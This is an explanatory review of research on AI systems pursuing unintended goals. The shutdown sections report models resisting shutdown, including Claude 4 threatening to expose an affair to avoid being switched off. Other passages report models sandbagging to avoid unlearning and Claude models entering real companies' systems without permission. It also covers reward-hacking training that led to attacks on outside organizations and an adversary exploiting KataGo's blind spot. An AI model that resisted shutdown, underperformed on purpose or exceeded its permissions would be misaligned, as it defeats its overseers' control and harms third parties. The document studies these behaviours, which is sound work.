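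KataGo's original network processes the board in small neighborhoods, which might encourage such a rule. But a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, failed too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent who understands what it has missed. Go programs have had other gaps too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that novices learn.

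Tseng and colleagues say that these programs fail to represent ring shapes, but an earlier study by Wang and colleagues complicates this. They compared KataGo's activity on a ring with its activity on a nearly identical position where one stone differed, breaking the ring. A few parts of one late layer responded very differently, and retraining changed the same parts. Something in the network is therefore sensitive to whether the ring is closed, although this could result from the mistaken verdict rather than from a representation of the shape.

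### Surprising moves and hidden errors

When AlphaZero uses an idea that people lack, its move often surprises them. The surprise alerts them that there is something to understand, and they can then study the position or look at the program's main line. But an unfamiliar idea can also lead to an ordinary move, so they won't always get this warning.

KataGo's concept of "alive" agreed with the human one in nearly every game, so its users had no such warning. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Suppose, for illustration, that a misjudged ring decides one ordinary game in 100,000. Someone who studied 10,000 games would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no such game. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can produce a ring in almost every game.

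Even when the rare case arises, observers may misread it. People have learned from moves like AlphaGo's move 37 that a strong program may be right when it seems wrong. A spectator who sees KataGo leave a large ring of stones undefended, with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, could easily conclude that it is right for reasons no human has seen. The spectator might not discover the program's mistake until the stones are captured.

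KataGo was trying to win but misjudged the position, whereas the next section covers cases of mistaken goals. An observer who expected KataGo to protect its groups when they were in danger would have been right about almost every group but wrong about the ring, which it did not defend.

It is encouraging that the adversary found KataGo's flaw by searching for ways to make it lose, without anyone having to think of rings first. In the example of the 101 choices, someone had to think of the rival aim before testing for it. The adversary's method needs a clear sign of failure, which the final score provides in Go. An adversary could search just as hard for errors in an AI system that had learned a near-copy of a concept such as harm, but people would first need a way to recognize when the system had got a case wrong.

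## Agents that learned to seek something other than the intended object

Unlike KataGo, some agents keep their skill in unfamiliar situations but use it for something their trainers never intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned it rewards. Goal misgeneralization occurs when such a program still acts capably in a situation unlike its training, but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal.

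This can happen only if the training is varied enough to teach general skills, since otherwise the program may just memorize a sequence of moves. There must also be another goal that coincides with the reward during training but not later.

### The moved coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

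Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, which could easily suggest an agent that wants the coin and is a little clumsy. But a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own algorithm, which can ask a person to choose between the possible goals.)

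"It moves right" describes the agent better than "it wants to reach the end". When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent also has a component called a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

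Another of their agents learned to seek keys, which were only a means to its reward. It had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned rewards. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory.

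To tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent pursues some goal $R$, or it is a device $d$ that reacts to what it observes by a rule with no goal behind it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99 percent probability of goal pursuit to paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and 6.7 percent to paths that mostly wandered.

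The same calculation gives probabilities only for the goals that people listed, which in this test were positions on the grid. If an agent pursued an unlisted goal, the method would return the closest listed one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write down a useful range of goals for a complex environment.

More varied training often solves the problem once someone knows what to vary. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of each level. Mazes required more variation, and an agent that learned to find cheese near the top-right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization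 via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an algorithm to select training situations where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, and reports that this helps.

### Color, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent seemed to have learned to follow color and ignore shape.

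Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The agent saw a shrunken picture of the maze, in which the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about 20 percent of the time. They built simpler mazes where both objects were always visible and trained more than 1,000 agents.

In the main experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, which set their networks' starting weights and the mazes they trained in. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained just as good at getting through the maze.

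The explanation lies in how the agents receive a picture, which is as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so on a black background the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

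An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training favors neither. If it relies on red, it cannot see a green line, so it goes to the gem. If it relies on green, the green line and the gem look equally bright, so it may choose by shape. This second agent would seem to choose by shape when the line is green but by color when the line is red, because it cannot see a red line.

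Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offering them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. How much an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how much it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of channel explains much of that variation but not all of it. Agents trained on a red line, which shows up in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. They should all have learned the same thing, and the researchers do not know why they didn't.

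Asking whether the agent goes by color or by shape therefore framed the question in human terms, and it may have had no good answer. An agent that looks for brightness in the green channel needs no concept of yellow, and its own concept covers green and white things too. An observer who answered "color" would wrongly expect it to ignore a green line.

Random seeds also produced rare outliers. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A random sample of ten of these agents would have had about a 2 percent chance of including it.

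The seed changed the training mazes as well as the starting weights, so the agents' training records were not identical. But each record showed much the same thing, a capable agent reaching yellow lines in random mazes. Nobody could have predicted from those successes which agents would later choose the gem, just as nobody could have predicted the 101st choice from the first 100 in the earlier example.

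### Inside a maze network

If an agent's behavior in training fits several possible aims, examining the network's internals might help distinguish them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

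The researchers then put the cheese elsewhere, in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, and in some it went to neither. So neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it goes to the corner" held in every maze, and the second failed more often. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to reach it.

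A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that works like a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 percent if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

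Watching the mouse had shown only that it often ended up at the cheese. The edits showed that the network represents where the cheese is and that this representation affects where the mouse goes. But the representation doesn't fully explain the mouse's path, because moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit did.

A commenter on an earlier account of the work suggested that these channels might hold the network's belief about where the cheese is, not its desire for the cheese. In the same way, a driver who hears that a restaurant has moved will drive somewhere else but is no hungrier than before. One of the researchers replied that any motive in a network must eventually be made up of simple operations like these. That is true, but the distinction still matters to anyone who wants to change what a system pursues, because correcting its beliefs about where things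 are will not do that.

The essay *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined a later layer of the same network, where one channel in effect steers the mouse upward. When the cheese was in its usual region, high activity in this channel meant the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel's activity often indicated the way to the corner, and the mouse still went up. Switching the channel off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 percent.

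Someone who had studied this channel only in training mazes would have wrongly labeled it "the cheese is up." Researchers who look inside a network therefore still need to test it outside its training distribution, because an internal state can be as ambiguous as behavior.

### One wrong concept or many tendencies

The mouse and the agent that follows the green channel make different kinds of mistake, though in both cases the agent appears to go to the wrong object. The green-channel agent seems to have one fairly stable aim, based on a concept that covers more than yellow lines. The mouse has at least two tendencies, and the layout of the maze determines which one it acts on.

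Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this distinction with two imaginary AIs that both seem to make people happy during training, by telling jokes, buying flowers and listening to people's troubles. The first pursues happiness, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, so once it is powerful enough it locks everyone in cells and fills them with opiates. The second had a mixture of goals other than happiness, such as getting energy and memory, which together happened to produce kind behavior in training but no longer do. Soares adds that an AI could have both faults, or go wrong in other ways.

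Soares thinks the two faults need different remedies. To fix the first AI, people must get its concept to match theirs even in extreme cases. To fix the second, they must get it to care about a particular concept. He worries that people who confuse the two faults will expect both to disappear as AI systems get better at understanding what people mean, although understanding a concept does not make a system pursue it.

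One critic replied that the difference is only a matter of degree, because the AI has the wrong goal in both cases, and whether a goal counts as one thing or many fragments depends on the concepts used to describe it. One of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiments also replied, and would not call the first case goal misgeneralization. If the reward was for making people happy and the opiates earn it, then the fault lies in the reward.

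The critic is right that there is no sharp line. Anyone can describe the mouse as having the single goal of reaching "the cheese if it is near, and otherwise the corner". A 2026 experiment also shows how several tendencies can add up to something that looks like one aim. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given color and shape. Most of the agents learned one object first and then another. Brown and Young then offered them 276 pairs of objects, some with colors or shapes that no agent had met, and gave each object a score $s$ for each agent such that

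$$P(\text{agent picks } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

This works only if an agent's choices are consistent. If *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, the agent should pick *A* over *B* 73 percent of the time and *A* over *C* 88 percent of the time. In 89.73 percent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents behaved much as if each had a single ranking of all the objects.

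Yet Brown and Young could predict these preferences fairly well by adding up separate values for each color and shape. Some values were left over from the first stage of training, even when the second stage no longer rewarded those colors or shapes, so an observer who knew only the most recent training would miss them. Shape also generally counted for more than color, the reverse of what the yellow gem had suggested.

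The distinction is still useful because it affects what an observer needs to know to predict behavior. For the agent that relies on green, the observer mostly needs to know what its concept covers. For the mouse, the observer also needs to know which tendency each maze will favor, which can change with the surroundings even if the mouse's concept of cheese is perfect.

### What carries over to larger systems

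All these agents are tiny by current standards. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. Most of the experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and Brown and Young's newer agents are hardly bigger. Brown and Young also used only one seed for each combination of training goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model hundreds of times to see which of its preferences arose by chance.

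For language models, the 2025 and 2026 evidence is less direct. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. This suggests that the random seed matters less in larger models, at least for predicting text. However, further training can still give two models different aims even if they predict text in the same way beforehand.

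Size alone does not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training situations fit both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The result does not establish how often this will happen.

A language model that has read about coins is unlikely to confuse a coin with the right-hand side of a screen, so Soares's second fault may be the more relevant one. Training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide this behavior, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. This is a possible example of the second fault because such a model, like the mouse, may seem to have the intended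 aim in one setting and a different one in another.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, since a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. This is one reason people dispute the motives ascribed to language models. Checking each step of a system's work may not reveal its aims either. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for such checks comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where a supervisor can judge each step separately, and does not show that these checks would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

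## Language models that resisted shutdown: rival accounts of the motive

Language models are trained on human writing, which includes many stories of people and machines fighting to stay alive, so they almost certainly represent survival in some form. This doesn't establish that they ever act in order to survive. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, reported that some language models had prevented their own shutdown, sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow it. Many observers concluded that the models wanted to survive.

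Small Wars Journal (2025) reported 79 successful acts of sabotage in 100 runs of OpenAI's o3, called this a "dangerous capacity for self-preservation" and alluded to *The Terminator*. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) and Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* raised the possibility of a "survival drive". At a US House hearing, Scott Perry cited Palisade's work as evidence that an AI had sometimes put its own goals ahead of its programmers'.

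### Rates by model and instruction

Palisade gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, Palisade warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It counted a model as resisting if the model still answered later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when they were given no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2 percent when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

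Live Science reports a very different result for Grok 4 with similar wording, a rise from 93 to 97 percent. The position of the instruction probably explains the conflict. Palisade tested its instructions in the user's message and, separately, in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. It found more resistance when they were in the system prompt. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority, so one would expect less resistance there from a model that was simply following instructions according to their authority.

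### An ambiguous order

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models were trying to obey two orders that conflicted. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they ran a similar test on the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had to collect a series of problems and submit all the answers at the end, so an early shutdown would make it fail the task. They then changed the wording and the timing, with 1,000 runs of each version:

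| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an order to comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No clear statement, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

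OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. Perfect records of this length don't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted in 0.3 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs.

The low figures in the first two rows exaggerate the resistance, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Failures included trying to save answers before shutting down, and looking around briefly before complying. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

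Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that its motive was to complete the task. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the problems or at least keep its progress. In 89 percent of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that the game will end early if you take the key. Most players would assume they had to find a way around the rule. A commenter preferred to compare it to a math quiz where the examiner has told you to let anyone who asks take your pen, and few people would respond by hiding the pen.

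### What clearer instructions did not remove

Palisade agrees that its results do not show a general wish to survive. According to Live Science, Palisade's researchers think the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to prioritize finishing tasks over carefully following instructions. They also considered a drive to survive and ambiguous instructions, but thought these "can't be the whole explanation".

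Ambiguous instructions do not easily explain the behavior of Grok 4, which still resisted in most runs after the user's message told it to allow the shutdown even at the expense of the task. Making the math problems harder barely changed how often models resisted. This counts a little against the escape-room account, since Gemini had sometimes taken the easiness of the problems as a hint that the real puzzle lay elsewhere. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported that a model controlling a robot had resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

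Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda took this as further evidence that small changes in wording matter a great deal and that any wish to survive is weak, though they allowed that a mild one might exist.

Finding a wording that stops a behavior does not by itself reveal the cause. A firm enough order can stop even a hungry person from eating. Palisade's researchers say of their own results that someone who tries enough prompts can produce or remove almost any behavior, so a single demonstration shows only that a model can act in a certain way.

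### How to test a motive

The way forward is to list the possible motives and look for a situation in which they predict different acts. Three accounts of the shutdown results make the following predictions:

| Change to the test | If the model aims to survive | If it aims to finish the task | If its orders are unclear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | resists | complies | complies | Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied |
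| The instructions clearly put shutdown first | resists if the aim is strong enough | resists if the aim is strong enough | complies | Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied, but Grok 4 often resisted |
| The same, plus a threat of deletion | resists more | no change | no change | Gemini, o3 and o4-mini still complied |

The first row is the best evidence against a survival drive. Models with such a drive would be expected to resist shutdown even after finishing their work, and these models never did. The second row suggests that models resisted for different reasons. Unclear orders may be enough to explain Gemini's behavior, whereas Grok 4 seems to have had a strong tendency to finish the task.

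The deletion threat was a weaker test than it looks. Gemini was already complying in every run, so the threat could have strengthened a mild wish to survive without visibly changing its behavior. Adding the threat to the version in which Gemini complied 84 percent of the time would have been more informative. If compliance had then dropped to, say, 70 percent, unclear orders could not have explained the drop.

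Changing only one thing at a time also helps. Google DeepMind's clear statement changed two, because it gave shutdown precedence and also told Gemini to comply by asking for the next problem as usual. The researchers added the second instruction after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown, so a few of the failures may have been attempts to obey.

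Gerson and Aditya (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, ran into the same difficulty with another test. They told models that any model scoring above 50 percent in arithmetic would not be deployed and would undergo "unlearning", which removes abilities. DeepSeek's model R1 can score nearly 100 percent but stayed at or below 50 in about 60 percent of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it was trying to do what the developers wanted rather than protect itself. R1 had read that they wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and inferred that they were asking it for a low score.

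Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence, and R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5 percent in one version and 4.2 percent in another. For o3, it fell from 31.6 percent to zero. They concluded that confusion explained the behavior, though they later became less confident about o3, whose full reasoning they could not read. But they had also lengthened the document and either told models to ignore the passage about consequences or moved it somewhere less prominent. A model that wanted to protect itself might also have stopped scoring low if it no longer noticed the threat. Deleting only the misleading sentence would have better separated the two explanations.

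Someone still has to think of the right motives to compare, as in the example of the 101 choices. *Model Incrimination* (2026) therefore makes generating hypotheses the first step in investigating a model's bad behavior.

The results so far don't rule out self-preservation in other settings. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post noted that models in that research seemed to resist even when they had no specific goal to protect, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task.

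### Human words without measurements

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that studies of misaligned AI borrow words such as "intention", "deception" and "awareness" from descriptions of human minds without defining them in measurable terms. They describe an earlier criticism by Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues said that researchers in both fields relied on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in what they studied.

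Gupta and colleagues point out that the same output can come from following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit such as "finish the task", or pursuing a real internal goal. They cite Palisade's work as a study that lacked the controls to separate these explanations. When they had language models grade the same set of answers under different rules, the share judged "misaligned" ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and the grader judged 5.88 percent of its coherent answers misaligned. A rate of 6 percent after training on harmful material may therefore reflect little more than the effect of unusual training.

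People are strongly tempted to describe machines in human terms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic animation of moving triangles and circles, which viewers described as a story of pursuit, fear and escape. The temptation is stronger with language models, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. Freire and colleagues want each psychological description of a machine to rest on a demonstrated capacity, but they do not reject all such descriptions.

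Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or "something resembling AI solidarity". These could be different motives. A model that dislikes harming anyone should protect a person as readily as another AI, whereas a model with a sense of solidarity should favor the AI. Without that comparison, the two names just describe the same observations in different words.

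### Whether the motive matters

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post replied that the argument over motives missed the danger. For almost any task, a system that can work out the consequences of being shut down has a reason to prevent it. A model that reaches this conclusion anew in each conversation is about as dangerous as one with a permanent wish to survive. An explicit instruction can block one unwanted act, but no list of instructions will cover every harmful step that might help with a task.

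One of the researchers answered that it matters a great deal whether a goal comes from the user's instructions or from the model itself. If models take their goals from instructions, people can also use instructions to set limits, for example by writing that a request to stop always comes first. A model with its own long-term goal might ignore that instruction. The commenter predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed, because the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange test.

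An owner who cannot switch off a system has a problem whatever the system's motive. But the motive affects what will happen next and what might help. A model that resists only to finish its work will let people switch it off afterward, and clearer orders may be enough to correct a confused model. Neither waiting nor giving clearer orders would be safe to rely on with a model that wanted to survive.

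The results also don't show how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that researchers find worrying behavior by searching for it. Thorstad adds that nothing of value was at stake in Palisade's test, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after Palisade clarified the instructions. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading understates the resistance of o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in about nine out of ten runs before they were instructed not to.

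### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

In 2026 Anthropic applied similar tests to incidents in which several Claude models had entered real organizations' computer systems without permission during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had made an honest mistake, since they regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also suspected the models of biased reasoning and recklessness. The models seemed to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to be willing to risk harm to complete the task. Anthropic confirmed both faults in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.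 It also looked for goals beyond the assigned task and for attempts to evade oversight, and found no evidence of either. It acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The evidence of bias is clearest for Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such signs in only about 1 percent of its steps. It could therefore recognize the evidence but seldom did while pursuing the task.

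Anthropic then edited the record of the incident and reran the model from chosen points. At one of these points, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, as often as before. If an honest mistake had been the only cause, correcting it should have changed the model's behavior. The model stopped taking the harmful step by its original route only when it was told bluntly that the target was live on the public internet. In 22 percent of those runs, it looked for a simulated alternative.

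Claude Opus 4.7 was different, because it had recognized that its target belonged to a real company. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission to be there, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. Anthropic therefore varied the evidence about reality and the evidence about permission separately:

| Change to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
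| Stronger evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that forbade access | 23% |
| A direct message to the model that forbade access | 0% |

The behavior depended on permission, not on whether the target was real. Someone who knew only the July explanation would have tried to prevent a repeat by making it clearer that the target was real, which would have had almost no effect on this model. Anthropic still called its conduct reckless because the model had almost never checked whether it had permission.

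A third model, which Anthropic had not released, seemed to keep going partly because it had no way to stop. When Anthropic edited the instructions to let it quit an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every run within four turns of learning that its assigned target was no longer available.

"Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" are human words too, but here they correspond to measured differences, such as the gap between 79 and 1 percent. It is less clear from the tests whether Mythos 5 knew that it was misreading the evidence. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Readings of its internal activity weakly suggested unstated doubts. Anthropic considers neither result decisive and warns that a rerun model may keep misbehaving partly because the record it starts from already contains misbehavior.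 Anthropic has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, access to the records for an independent investigation.

Anthropic did not find a single cause in the models' training, but one experiment supports Palisade's suspicion about reinforcement learning. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed it to earn rewards by cheating. The model pursued high scores even when this required harmful actions. In a simulation based on another company's security incident, it attacked an outside organization in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison did.

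## Distinctions inside language models that have no human name

Every explanation of why language models resisted shutdown relied on a human idea, such as survival, finishing a task or following an unclear order. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider that no human idea may fit. A model's choices might depend on an internal variable that combines oversight, available tools, uncertainty and progress on the task in a way that people have no concept for. Observers could accurately describe all of the model's past behavior as "self-preserving" but would predict its next action wrongly once the variable led to a different action than a survival motive would.

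Pierucci and colleagues call such a variable a xeno-representation, after the Greek word for "stranger". Let *M* be all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let *H* be the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as refusal, sentiment or location. The xeno-representations are the remainder:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

People couldn't describe a xeno-representation even by combining familiar concepts, so a distinction doesn't belong to *X* just because it has no name. English has no everyday word for the lighter blue that Russian speakers call *goluboy*, but "light blue" describes it well enough. People can also combine familiar concepts into new ones, as they did with mermaids.

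The size of *X* depends on what counts as an adequate match, which Pierucci and colleagues leave open. *X* may be empty if the standard is loose, but a strict standard would put nearly every concept in a model in *X*, because its boundaries differ at least slightly from ours. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) leans toward the strict standard and describes what researchers find in a model as a machine concept with "some overlap with human concepts". *X* can also shrink as people learn a model's concepts, as when grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas.

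### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that possible distinctions far outnumber descriptions. A network's internal state at each point in its calculation is a list of activity levels. A distinction separates the states that have some property from those that don't, so each distinction corresponds to a set of states. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that even an endless list could not include all these sets. But every description is a finite string of symbols, and an endless list can include all such strings. Some sets therefore have no description.

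Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2ᴺ sets of states. Even two units that can each take 256 values have 65,536 joint states, and so about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ sets of states. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are only about 10²⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, so almost none of the sets has a description that short.

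This doesn't show that a trained network uses any nameless distinction. A digital thermometer with 65,536 possible readings has just as many sets of readings, and nobody thinks it has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of the sets are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses distinctions beyond human concepts.

Another problem with the infinite version of the argument is that it relies on sets with no description, which a network cannot use. A network's weights fit in a computer file, so anything the network calculates has a finite description, even if it is only "whatever this file computes at this unit". If xeno-representations exist, people could therefore specify them exactly without understanding them. Pierucci and colleagues similarly distinguish designating a representation, for example by its coordinates, from interpreting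 it.

### How to recognize a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a possible xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure again across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it changes the model's later calculations or behavior.
3. Attempts to describe its meaning give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself stays the same.

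For the second test, they recommend comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. They also recommend confirming the effect on data that wasn't used to find the candidate, since searching through enough structures will turn up some striking effects by chance.

Consider a hypothetical feature that is active for a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late step in a computer program that changes its result. People might label it "violated expectation", but the feature might represent something more specific that this phrase only approximates.

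The third test, that a candidate has no good description yet, is the weakest because it depends on how hard people have tried to find one. For example, the behavior of the maze agents trained to reach a yellow line made much more sense once researchers looked at the separate color channels. A candidate that passes the test now may still get a good description later.

All the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical. Some are merely odd, such as one that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a particular letter, a pattern anyone can understand once it is pointed out.

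Language models may use nameless distinctions even though researchers keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues argue that most methods search for familiar ones. A probe needs examples that people have labeled, and other techniques start from a trait that someone has already described in words. Even when researchers extract features without labels, they usually judge the result by whether people can name what they found. Suppose researchers look for 200 named concepts in a network and find them all. They would get the same result whether the network used no nameless distinctions or 10,000 of them.

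There is also evidence that some features looked nameless because of the networks and tools of the time. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary improvements to the network's design made 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing its size or training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. This weakens the case for a large *X*, but an easily labeled neuron can still differ from the human concept in rare cases, as KataGo's judgment of living groups did.

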